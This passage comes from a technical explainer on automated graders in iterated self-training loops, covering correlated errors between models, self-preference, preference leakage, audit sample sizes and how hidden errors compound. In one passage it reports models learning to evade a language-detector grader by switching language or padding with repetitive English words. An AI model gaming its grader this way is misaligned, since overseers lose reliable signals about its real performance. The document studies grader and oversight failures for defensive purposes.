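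The rate was 35 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10 to 12 per cent for the best graders. More accurate graders generally had lower rates, but two reward models with similar accuracy on the original pairs, about 83 per cent, had different rates. The added features overturned 11 per cent of one model's correct choices and 23 per cent of the other's. Length and attractive formatting were among the hardest features for graders to ignore.

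Some of these changes are just instability. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the grader, 384 correct choices became wrong, but 291 wrong ones became correct. The difference between the two counts is better evidence of bias than the first count alone. The method also tests only for flaws a developer thinks to plant. It can find some of the flaws the grader misses, but it can't show how often live outputs contain such flaws.

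### Why related models share errors

A grader often checks an answer by solving the problem itself. If it reaches the same wrong answer as the model, it accepts the answer. Models trained on similar data in similar ways are more likely to make the same mistakes, so β can be high even when the grader is more capable than the model.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this kind of coincidence happens. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, because some wrong options are more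 tempting than others. But models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed on errors more than other pairs did. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more, even when they had neither in common.

Kim and colleagues then scored models using another model's answers as the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The researchers recommend calibrating each pair of model and grader against true answers.

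Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested models as graders more directly. They had 37 open-weight models, with up to 72 billion parameters, solve problems from nine benchmarks and then judge answers written by themselves, by other members of their family and by models from other families. To compare the pairings, they used a measure called verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

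In the 1,000-output example, this is 84 − 70 = 14 percentage points. It estimates how much accuracy would improve if the model kept trying until the grader accepted an answer. When the researchers ran that procedure with 144 pairings, allowing up to ten attempts, the measured improvements followed the estimates closely.

Graders helped most with answers from other model families and least with their own answers. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. To check whether similarity explained this, Lu and colleagues compared the written solutions of each pair of models. The more similar the solutions were, the more wrong answers the grader accepted, even when the two models came from different families. Family is therefore only a rough guide to whether two models share errors. Gains were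 also larger in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

The comparison doesn't prove that a grader accepts a model's errors because the two are similar. Similar models may also have similar ability, and some kinds of error may be both common and hard to detect. A study of medical images separates these explanations more carefully.

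### Own errors in medical image questions

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models answer questions about medical images from five datasets. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted an average of 71.0 per cent of the wrong ones. That figure alone might just mean that the models accept almost any answer.

The researchers therefore collected the wrong answers from all six models and had every model judge each one without being told which model wrote it. This produced 122,364 judgments. Their statistical model accounted for differences in how lenient the graders were and how convincing each model's errors were, then estimated how much more likely a grader was to accept an error because it was its own.

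All six graders showed this effect. Their odds of accepting an error were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high for their own errors as for comparable errors by other models. A grader that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70 per cent of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and about 90 per cent at 8.53.

Jin and colleagues used 1,200 answers, half of them correct, to test whether the graders simply favoured their own answers, right or wrong. The graders favoured their own correct answers, but on average they favoured their own wrong answers by 7.1 percentage points more (95 per cent interval, 2.2 to 12.0). Only three of the six graders clearly showed this difference individually. A general preference for familiar output therefore explains part of the effect, and shared mistakes seem to explain some of the rest.

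Having the grader solve the problem afresh, without seeing the model's answer, helped little when the grader and the model were the same. Fresh attempts corrected only 8 per cent of 1,503 wrong answers, and 76 per cent of the attempts repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it.

A narrower check accepted fewer wrong answers. The model first identified a visual detail on which two competing answers disagreed, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. Averaged over the five datasets, this cut the share of wrong answers accepted from about 73 to 40 per cent. But the published accuracy figures imply that the share of correct answers rejected rose from about 16 to 38 per cent, so a loop using this check would need a reliable teacher to handle the extra rejections.

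### Preference leakage

A grader can also become related to a model through training. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named for the inflated scores a judge gives to a model trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. A corrective loop creates this relationship when the same large model serves as both teacher and grader.

To measure the effect, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge comparisons between the copies. The leakage score shows how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student:

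leakage = (own judge's win rate − average of both judges' win rates) / average of both judges' win rates

The published score averages this figure over the two students. If GPT-4o picks its own student in 60 per cent of comparisons and Gemini picks that student in 40 per cent, the average is 50 per cent and the leakage for that student is 20 per cent.

With Mistral 7B as the student, leakage was 23.6 per cent between GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4 per cent between Llama and Gemini, and about zero between GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with a larger student, Qwen2.5 14B. Both large figures involve Gemini, so the amount of leakage may depend heavily on which judges a developer compares.

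Closer relationships produced more leakage in the GPT-4o and Gemini comparison:

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Average leakage |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had trained on the judge's outputs, then answered new prompts | 22.3% |
| The writer had trained on the judge's outputs, then answered the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9% |
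| A model from an older series by the same company | 2.8% |

Leakage also varied with the training rule, from 23.6 per cent when the students imitated written answers to 5.2 per cent when the large models only chose between pairs of answers for DPO. This suggests that a corrective loop, which copies the teacher's wording, is more exposed to leakage than a loop that uses the same model only to rank outputs.

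Much of the effect appears to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic cues, leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. The judges couldn't reliably pick out their own students' answers when asked, yet a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82 per cent of the time. Asking a grader whether it recognises an output is therefore a poor test for leakage.

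The leakage score compares judges with one another, so it can't show which judge is right. A smaller test against human choices suggests that the bias causes real mistakes. GPT-4's rate of wrongly preferring an answer was 17.8 points higher when the answer came from a related student. Telling it to avoid the bias didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a separate calibration set reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

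In a corrective loop, leakage can be mistaken for improvement. The model learns to write like the teacher and the grader rejects fewer answers, but some of that drop may come from the change in style. Only a check against the truth can show whether the answers have actually improved.

### Whether a grader from another company helps

Both kinds of evidence suggest choosing a grader unrelated to the model and the teacher. But among the strongest models, graders from different companies can still make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs with known rankings. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as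 independent judges would.

In a wider comparison that included three Gemini models, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies (0.42) as among the Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between these frontier judges' errors and those of small open-weight judges was only 0.07.

Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the reference rankings, since good judges would all appear to err on the same mislabelled pair. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. That result is less reassuring for judges that make few errors, because even a few bad labels could account for much of their overlap.

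Shared errors also reduce the value of a panel. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the panel provides roughly as much independent evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

separate judges. For the ten weaker judges, with a correlation of 0.206, this comes to 3.5. Adding judges with different errors helps, but it doesn't always make the panel more accurate. A mixed panel of 11 strong and weak judges had the independent evidence of 3.8 judges, against 1.4 for the GPT, Claude and Grok panel. Yet its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three strong judges.

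Even a different type of grader may repeat the errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automatic judge, on tasks with scoring rubrics. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and a second vendor's decision model had correlated errors on six of seven sets of graded material. Shared training is one possible cause. Other possible causes are unstated conventions in the rubrics and disagreement among the human raters, which changing the grader would not fix.

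Lu and colleagues' finding that other model families make better graders still holds for the open-weight models they tested, which varied widely in ability. Frontier models may have become similar enough that it matters less which company made the grader. The safest way to choose is to run each candidate grader on wrong answers from the model that will be deployed, and compare their β and false-reject rates. A panel of graders can reduce errors, but it can't serve as an independent audit, because it would miss the errors its members share, which are the ones an audit is meant to find.

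### Auditing the live loop

Test problems rarely match live traffic, and the mismatch grows as users and models change. An independent audit of a random sample of live outputs avoids this problem. Depending on the task, the audit could rely on an expert with access to the source documents, a full run of the software, or an outcome that becomes known later. Human auditors should not see the grader's verdict, which could sway them.

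The audit must include accepted outputs, because the blind spot consists of wrong answers that the grader accepted. Many review processes look mainly at rejected outputs, since those are already in a queue. Reviewing those can reveal false rejects and bad replacements from the teacher, but it cannot find wrongly accepted answers. Reviewing only low-scoring accepted outputs misses errors that the grader scores highly. A developer can add such targeted checks to find more faults, but should estimate the error rate from the random sample.

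To estimate β itself, the developer also needs a sample of rejected outputs. In the 1,000-output example, the grader accepted 750 outputs and rejected 250. Suppose audits find that 16 per cent of the accepted sample and 72 per cent of the rejected sample are wrong. That implies 120 accepted errors and 180 rejected ones, so

β = 120 / (120 + 180) = 0.40

If the budget allows only one sample, it should come from the accepted outputs. The share of those that are wrong shows how often the grader's approval is mistaken, and it is also the share of bad examples in a self-training set.

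How many to check depends on how precise the answer must be. If an audit of 100 accepted outputs finds 16 errors, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 10 to 24 per cent. These intervals use the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions. With p as the share of errors found, n as the number of outputs audited and z = 1.96, the limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

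Quadrupling the audit roughly halves the width of the interval:

| Accepted outputs audited | Errors found | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 10% to 24% |
| 400 | 64 | 13% to 20% |
| 1,600 | 256 | 14% to 18% |

An audit that finds no errors also has a margin of uncertainty. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). A clean audit of 300 therefore supports the claim that the rate is probably below 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the sample size approximates this upper limit, which is about 3 per cent for a clean audit of 100 and 0.3 per cent for one of 1,000.

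Detecting a change between rounds takes more work. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a developer needs nearly 700 audited outputs in each round. A monthly check of 50 would catch a collapse but would probably miss a gradual decline. The sample must also consist of separate cases, because ten judgments on the same output, or ten near-identical outputs, aren't ten independent observations. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28 per cent of their comparisons, counting every judge's vote as a separate observation produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each pair of answers once.

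### Re-estimating β after each round

Auditing is expensive, so a developer may want to measure the grader's error rates once and use them to correct its figures from then on. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating those rates on a set of answers that both people and the grader have judged, then using them to correct the raw score. In terms of β and the false-reject rate, the standard correction is

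share correct = (share accepted − β) / (1 − β − false-reject rate)

For the 1,000-output example, this gives (0.75 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40 − 0.10) = 0.70, which is the true figure. The reported interval should reflect uncertainty in both the sample used to measure the grader and the sample being scored. The correction becomes unstable when the grader is poor. Here the denominator is 0.5, so a one-point error in the acceptance rate becomes a two-point error in the result.

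Retraining creates a further problem because β depends on both the model and the grader. Suppose the next model is right 80 per cent of the time, but its errors are subtler, so β rises to 0.60. With the same false-reject rate, the grader accepts 84 per cent of its outputs. A developer who still uses the old β of 0.40 will calculate an error rate of 12 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

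*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against applying one model's calibration to another without a specific justification. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest leftover bias can make the worse one look better. A developer deciding whether to release the next round's model should therefore audit fresh outputs from both versions, including accepted outputs from each.

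## Predicting what repeated rounds do under a fixed grader

An audit shows how many errors the grader misses now. Whether those errors remain after ten rounds depends on how each round changes the mix of outputs, which simple mathematics can predict if the grader stays fixed. In self-training, an undetected error spreads if the grader favours it over a correct answer and dies out if the grader favours the correct answer. In a corrective loop, undetected errors tend to persist because no training example targets them.

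### How a small advantage compounds

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies image generators retrained on pictures that users picked. Midjourney users, for example, choose which of four images to enlarge for each prompt. The mathematics is the same when a grader picks the pictures.

In each round the model generates K candidates, and the grader picks one. If r(x) is the score of output x, the chance of picking candidate k is

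e^r(x_k) / [e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_K)]

The next model learns to imitate the picks. Given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any distribution, it reproduces them exactly, so its probability of producing x is

p_next(x) = p(x) × average of K·e^r(x) / [e^r(x) + sum of e^r over the K − 1 rivals]

When K is large, the bracket divided by K is close to the average of e^r over all the model's outputs. That average is the same for every x, so

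p_next(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / (average of e^r)

Each round therefore multiplies the probability of each output x by e^(r(x)) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds, the probability of x is proportional to p₀(x)·e^(t·r(x)), where p₀ is the original model.

The same expression appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to maximise

average score − λ × KL(new model, original model)

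KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's outputs have moved from the original's, and λ sets the penalty for moving. The best model under this objective has probabilities proportional to p₀(x)·e^(r(x)/λ). Setting λ = 1/t turns this into p₀(x)·e^(t·r(x)), the same expression as for t rounds of picking and imitating, so those rounds are equivalent to RLHF with a KL penalty of 1/t. Each additional round therefore has the same effect as lowering the penalty, even if the developer only ever imitates picked outputs.

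Suppose 5 per cent of a model's answers are of one wrong type, which scores 0.5 higher than everything else. In a direct comparison, the grader would pick the wrong answer 62 per cent of the time. Its share grows as follows:

| Rounds | Share with many candidates per pick | Share with two candidates per pick |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 8% | 6% |
| 3 | 19% | 9% |
| 6 | 51% | 17% |
| 10 | 89% | 34% |

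Fewer candidates slow the growth but don't stop it. With no score advantage, the share stays at 5 per cent in both columns.

Many developers always keep the highest-scoring candidate instead of picking with these probabilities, so the size of the advantage doesn't matter. If the wrong type always scores slightly higher than everything else, keeping the best of four candidates raises its share from 5 per cent to 19 per cent after one round, 56 per cent after two and 96 per cent after three.

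Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r is an output's score, rises every round until all the model's outputs have the same score. The model then produces only the highest-scoring outputs it could produce at the start, in their original proportions. The proof does not show whether those outputs are correct.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images, and they selected 2,500 based on a classifier's scores. When the score was the classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model was producing almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. A second score measured how confident the classifier was, whatever the class. The class proportions still became steadily more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Three separate runs gave similar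 results. A developer could easily miss this kind of bias because class is not an explicit part of the scoring rule.

The theory's main idealisation is that each model fits its training targets perfectly. A real model may learn only part of each round's shift, which would slow the growth, or extend a rewarded habit to prompts where it never appeared, which would speed up the growth. A trained network can also generalise to new errors, whereas the theory rules out any output that had zero probability at the start.

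The other assumption, that the score is fixed, fits an automatic grader better than it fits people. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model users whose tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. In their model, if training uses only selected outputs, any distinct output with a large enough initial lead can take over, so the starting point determines the outcome. This result matters for a developer who plans to update the grader with ratings from the model's own users.

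### Accept or reject, round by round

Many graders only accept or reject. The multiplier is then an output's chance of acceptance:

next share = current share × acceptance rate for that type / overall acceptance rate

In the 1,000-output example, 70 per cent of the outputs are correct, 20 per cent contain visible errors and 10 per cent contain hidden ones. The grader accepts 90 per cent of the correct outputs, 10 per cent of those with visible errors and all of those with hidden errors. Each new model imitates the accepted outputs exactly. For comparison, the last column shows a grader with the same overall error rates whose mistakes are random, so it accepts 40 per cent of wrong outputs of either kind.

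| Round | Correct | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Total error | Grader accepts | Total error if misses were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 75.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 84.0% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 16.0% | 89.2% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 0.3% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 91.3% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 83.6% | under 0.1% | 16.4% | 16.4% | 91.6% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 82.1% | under 0.1% | 17.9% | 17.9% | 91.8% | 1.6% |
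| 5 | 80.5% | under 0.1% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 91.9% | 0.7% |

Total error halves in the first round because the grader removes most of the visible errors. By the second round few visible errors are left, and hidden errors start to grow faster than visible ones fall. Total error passes its original 30 per cent in round 11, and wrong answers outnumber right ones from round 19. The acceptance rate rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would think the model was steadily improving.

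In the first round, the two graders have the same β, the same false-reject rate and the same total error after retraining. Yet by round five the error rate is 19.5 per cent in the hidden-error case and 0.7 per cent with random misses. One measurement of β therefore can't predict the outcome. The developer also needs to know whether the misses concentrate on particular kinds of error, which measuring β again after a round would help show. With random misses β stays at 0.40, but in the hidden-error case it rises to 0.85 and then 0.98, because the errors that remain are the ones the grader accepts.

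The ratio of hidden errors to correct answers grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each round, only because the grader rejects some correct answers. If the grader accepted every correct answer, visible errors would disappear, hidden errors would rise to 12.5 per cent of outputs and the mix would then stop changing. Zhou and colleagues found that false rejects do almost no harm in one round of imitation, but over many rounds they can make hidden errors increasingly common relative to correct answers.

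Total error also depends on which correct answers the grader rejects. Suppose it always rejects one style, used in a tenth of correct answers, and accepts all other correct answers. The model drops that style in the first round. The grader then accepts every correct answer the model gives, and total error settles at 13.7 per cent instead of climbing.

Reinforcement learning follows a similar rule. *Rate or Fate?* derives how the share of wrong answers changes under GRPO and finds that the direction depends only on

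J = acceptance rate for correct answers − acceptance rate for wrong answers

If J is positive, wrong answers die out and grading errors affect only how long that takes, but if J is negative, wrong answers take over. The researchers added artificial errors to the grading while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

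For the whole 1,000-output batch, J is 0.5, as calculated earlier, which predicts success. For the hidden errors alone, J is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which predicts failure. The analysis assumes that all wrong answers have the same acceptance rate, so it describes the last column of the table better than the others.

All these calculations hold acceptance rates constant, but the rates can change under a fixed grader. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a grader that rejected every correct answer written in English. At first, almost all correct answers were rejected. Then a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model inserted repetitive English words that fooled the language detector. The false-reject rate fell quickly, and performance improved after a delay. The paper also notes that if a grader rejects everything in one domain, training there can at best plateau, because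 the model gets no useful signal.

### Why filtered retraining ends at the grader's answer

The accept-or-reject example treats errors as separate types. Many faults are matters of degree, such as an estimate that is slightly too high or a summary that is slightly too long. Yi and colleagues analyse this case with linear regression, in which an outcome y depends on inputs x through unknown coefficients θ:

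y = x·θ + noise

The model estimates θ from a few real examples and generates new values of y from that estimate. The grader has its own centre, θ_c, and accepts values of y close enough to x·θ_c. The model then re-estimates θ from the accepted values alone, and the process repeats.

The simplest version estimates a single average. Suppose the true average is 0 and the first model's estimate is exactly right. Each model's outputs vary around its estimate with a standard deviation of 1, and the grader accepts anything between −1 and 2. The grader rejects more low values than high ones, so the accepted outputs average 0.23. The next model centres its outputs there, and with plenty of data its successors move to 0.35, 0.42, 0.46 and 0.48. The estimates settle at 0.5, the middle of the accepted range, which in this version is the verifier's "knowledge center".

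A stricter grader with the same centre moves the model to that centre faster but doesn't change where it ends up. Tightening the threshold therefore can't correct a biased grader. If the grader rejects on one side only, there is no centre to settle at, and Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate drifts without limit. For example, a grader that penalised short answers but never long ones could push length up round after round.

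Filtering can still help at first, because a model trained on little data is wrong partly by chance. Pulling its estimate towards the grader's centre shrinks that random error. For a single average, the expected squared error after one round is approximately

σ² × [m₁² + (m₂² + m₁m₃)/n₀ + m₂/n₁]

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, n₀ is the number of real examples, and n₁ is the number of accepted synthetic ones. The other terms describe how the filter changes the noise when the model's estimate is exactly right: m₁ is the average shift, m₂ is the fraction of the variance that remains, and m₃ measures how lopsided the remaining noise is. Without filtering, the original model's error is σ²/n₀. An unbiased grader has m₁ = m₃ = 0, and because m₂ is below 1, enough synthetic data always improves on that error.

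Applying the theory to an invented case shows the three outcomes that Yi and colleagues identify. The model starts from 100 real examples and then generates unlimited synthetic data. The grader accepts values within 1.5 standard deviations of its centre. The table gives approximate squared error, with the starting error set to 1:

| Distance of the grader's centre from the truth | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Eventually |
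|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.11 standard deviations | 0.55 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 5.5 | 12 | 21 | 25 |

The model keeps improving under an unbiased grader and gets worse from the start under a strongly biased one. With a mild bias, which Yi and colleagues consider the most relevant case in practice, the error nearly halves in one round, returns to its starting level by the fourth and ends 20 per cent above that level. A developer who tested only the first round would therefore have good evidence that the loop worked, even though continuing it would be a mistake.

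Whether filtering helps depends on how much real data the model was trained on. A model trained on very little has a large random error that the filter can reduce, so it can improve even if the grader is noticeably biased. The same grader can make a well-trained model worse, because that model has less random error to remove.

#### The tests on digits and news summaries

In experiments with handwritten digits, Yi and colleagues trained a verifier to tell real images from generated ones and kept the top 10 per cent of the generator's output for each digit. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. Starting from 500 real images, the best model reached an FID of 21.17 after 40 rounds, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. With weaker verifiers, trained on fewer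 real images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. When the generator started from all 60,000 images, filtering did not improve it but prevented the collapse that occurred without a filter.

FID kept improving, but a second measure, the negative evidence lower bound, improved for only the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened. This loss is based on how well the model accounts for real test images. By round 50 it had reached about 111, compared with 92 for the model trained on all the real data. Schedules that added 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 synthetic images each round ended at similar values, so adding more images changed how fast the loss moved but had little effect on its final value. The verifier rewarded realistic-looking digits but gave little weight to the range of real handwriting, and the model improved only on what the verifier rewarded.

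The test on language used XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. A model with 135 million parameters summarised the training articles, and in each of 15 rounds the researchers retrained it on the 12.5 per cent of summaries that shared the most words with the human-written references. Its test score rose and then levelled off, while unfiltered retraining brought no clear gain. This shows that filtering can help a language model over several rounds. But the filter used the true references and the same word-overlap measure as the test, so the experiment can't show what happens to errors that a grader misses.

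The theory also assumes that one set of coefficients is right and lies inside the range the grader allows. Open-ended writing may have no single right answer, as Yi and colleagues acknowledge. The linear model also adds fresh noise of the original size every round, so its outputs shift without becoming less varied. In Ferbach and colleagues' analysis, the model reproduces the filtered outputs exactly and variety shrinks. A language model could both drift towards the grader's preferred answer and lose alternatives to it.

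### The error floor in a corrective loop

Rajput and colleagues derive the size of the error floor that a corrective loop leaves by splitting the model's errors into two parts. If q₀ is the initial error rate and β₀ the initial blind-spot rate, then

visible errors: d₀ = q₀(1 − β₀)

blind errors: b₀ = q₀β₀

Suppose each round removes a fraction c of the visible errors. After t rounds, (1 − c)^t·d₀ are left, which approaches zero. The blind errors produce no corrections, so they stay at b₀. If the teacher's mistakes also disappear, only the blind errors reach users, and the delivered error rate settles at

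floor = q₀β₀

In the 1,000-output example this is 0.30 × 0.40 = 12 per cent.

Learning to fix visible errors may also fix some blind ones. Let γ be the amount of blind error removed for each unit of visible error removed. The visible errors removed over all rounds add up to d₀, so the floor becomes

floor = q₀β₀ − γq₀(1 − β₀)

With γ = 0.5, the floor in the example falls from 12 to 3 per cent. The floor therefore depends heavily on γ, which a developer can't work out from the grader's verdicts. If the loop also imitates accepted outputs, it reinforces the blind errors each round, and the final error rate is higher than in the corrective loop.

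The formula treats every accepted error as permanently hidden, which is too pessimistic for some errors. Of the 120 accepted errors in the example, 20 are of a kind the grader usually catches. The loop has 180 corrections for errors like those, so it would probably remove these 20 too, leaving a delivered error rate of 10 per cent. The formula is also too optimistic, because the grader keeps rejecting a tenth of the correct answers, and a teacher that is wrong one time in ten would turn some of them into errors. That adds about 1 percentage point of delivered error, however good the model becomes.

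#### The simulation and two remedies

Rajput and colleagues tested the prediction in a simulation because their real student models got worse under corrective training. The simulated student, a simple classifier, sorted inputs into ten classes over eight rounds, with 20 random seeds. The grader accepted every answer for inputs in a fixed region covering 70 per cent of the total. Elsewhere, it compared the student's answer with a stronger classifier's. The teacher was always right. The initial error rate was 0.438 and β₀ was 0.764, which gives a predicted floor of 0.33.

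| Loop | Student's own error rate at the end | Delivered error rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen student, no retraining | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Self-training plus teacher corrections | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Corrective | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Perfect grader, training only on rejected answers | 0.28 | 0 |

Both imperfect loops finished below 0.33, so learning spread into the blind region. The corrective result implies a γ of about 0.83. As predicted, self-training kept more errors than the corrective loop, but it didn't raise delivered error above its starting level. This differs from the accept-or-reject example because the student here also learned from correct teacher labels and generalised from them easily. The grader's estimate of delivered error stayed near 5 per cent throughout.

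Compared with the corrective loop, a perfect grader lowered the student's own error rate by only 2 percentage points but lowered delivered error by 25 points. In this simulation, most of the harm from the blind spot came from errors the gate let through, and little came from the training data. The balance might differ for a student with more capacity to learn.

Rajput and colleagues tried two remedies. One was an ensemble of four graders with independent blind regions, which rejected an answer if any grader objected. It cut β from 0.76 to 0.40 and the floor from 0.25 to 0.14, but needed four grader calls per query. Real graders share many errors, so an ensemble of four would probably help less.

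The other remedy was to check a random 40 per cent of items against the truth and use the errors found for training. This lowered the floor only to 0.22. Rajput and colleagues say that most checks fell where the grader could already detect errors, but that explanation fits poorly with a blind region covering 70 per cent of inputs. The student's limited capacity is a likelier reason. Even when it trained on true labels for every item, its error rate was 0.25. An unchanged grader would accept about three quarters of those errors, leaving a delivered error rate near 0.19. The checks therefore achieved about half of the possible reduction. Checking 40 per cent of live traffic would be impractical for most developers, and they would still need a separate independent audit.

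The simulation's design almost guarantees a floor, because the grader never sends anything from the blind region for correction. The large spillover and the gap between corrective training and self-training were less predictable. Both findings depend on an artificial task with a blind region that never moves, whereas a language model's errors change as it learns, and its users' questions change too.

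### What fresh real data changes

Mixing reliable data from outside the loop into every round dilutes the hidden errors. How much is enough depends on how strongly the grader favours them. Suppose a share f of each round's training data consists of verified correct answers to the same kinds of prompt. A rare hidden error then shrinks if

(1 − f) × acceptance rate for the error < acceptance rate for correct answers

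In the 1,000-output example, the acceptance rates are 1 and 0.9, so the developer needs f above 10 per cent. With 20 per cent verified data, hidden errors fall to 6.5 per cent by round five instead of rising to 19.5 per cent. With 5 per cent verified data, they still grow, reaching about 15 per cent by round five and eventually half of all outputs.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a more general limit for loops that pick one of K candidates. If the picked outputs make up a share s of the training data, and s is below 1/K, no output can ever become more than

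(1 − s) / (1 − sK)

times as common as it is in the outside data. With four candidates and 10 per cent picked outputs, the limit is 1.5, so a wrong type with a 5 per cent share could never exceed 7.5 per cent. This is a strong guarantee, but it requires at least three quarters of the training data to come from outside the loop when K is 4. In their CIFAR-10 test, two thirds of the data was real. The ten classes stayed roughly equal, and the average score still rose before levelling off.

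The outside data also has its own errors. Ferbach and colleagues' guarantee still holds if the developer uses saved outputs from the original model as the outside data, but the loop then stays close to that model, including its mistakes. Such data can limit drift without making the model more correct.

Wei and colleagues show that with enough outside data, the loop reaches the same end point wherever it starts, even when users' preferences drift. With a moderate setting for how sharply users choose, their bound on one retraining step would guarantee this only if the outputs users picked made up less than 1 per cent of the data. The proof uses conservative bounds, so the true threshold may be much higher.

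Keeping old synthetic data weakens the effect of fresh data. Hardt compares two ways of mixing real data with unfiltered model outputs. If each round uses only new real data and the latest model's outputs, with a real share of f, the gap between the model and the real distribution shrinks by a factor of 1 − f every round. With f at 10 per cent, about 35 per cent of the gap remains after ten rounds. If the developer keeps all earlier data and adds to it in the same proportions, the gap shrinks only in proportion to

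(size of the pool)^(−f)

The pool must then grow tenfold to remove about a fifth of the gap. A filter would change these figures, but each new batch of real data would still be a smaller part of a growing pool, which is why the gap closes more slowly over time.

Fresh data doesn't fully restore variety, according to *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), which proposes alternating between conflicting scores from round to round so that no single preference dominates. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, add that if malicious users pick outputs by a score that runs against true preferences, the loop may no longer converge on what genuine users want, and that real data alone is not a sufficient defence.

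### Making a forecast

To apply these results, a developer can sort the errors from an audit into types and estimate how often the grader accepts each type. The developer can then compare those rates with how often the grader accepts correct answers to similar prompts.

| Loop | Hidden errors grow | They persist | They shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking by score | They score higher than correct answers | They tie with correct answers for the top score | They score lower |
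| Imitating accepted outputs | The grader accepts them more often than correct answers | The acceptance rates are equal | The grader accepts them less often, or there is enough fresh verified data |
| Imitating teacher replacements | The teacher makes the same errors | Corrections don't generalise to them | Corrections do generalise to them |
| Filtering a quantity such as length | The grader's centre is further from the truth than the model is | The model has reached the grader's centre | The grader's centre is closer to the truth |

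For a loop that imitates accepted outputs, the ratio of acceptance rates also predicts how quickly errors grow relative to correct answers. If the grader accepts an error type 95 per cent of the time and correct answers 90 per cent of the time, the ratio of those errors to correct answers grows by 5.6 per cent a round and doubles in about 13 rounds. If the grader always accepts the error and still accepts 90 per cent of correct answers, the ratio doubles in fewer than seven rounds.

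Determining the direction correctly can take many verified outputs. To have an 80 per cent chance of telling acceptance rates of 95 and 90 per cent apart at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a developer needs about 435 verified outputs of each kind. For a rare error, that may be more than any audit can supply. In that case, the developer can still run the calculation with the highest plausible acceptance rate and use the result to decide how many rounds to allow before the next audit.

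## What iterated RLAIF and self-training runs have found

In theory, training against a fixed grader can produce early gains that later rounds extend, halt or reverse. All three outcomes have occurred in experiments with language models, but most of these experiments ran for five rounds or fewer, and in many the grader changed along with the model.

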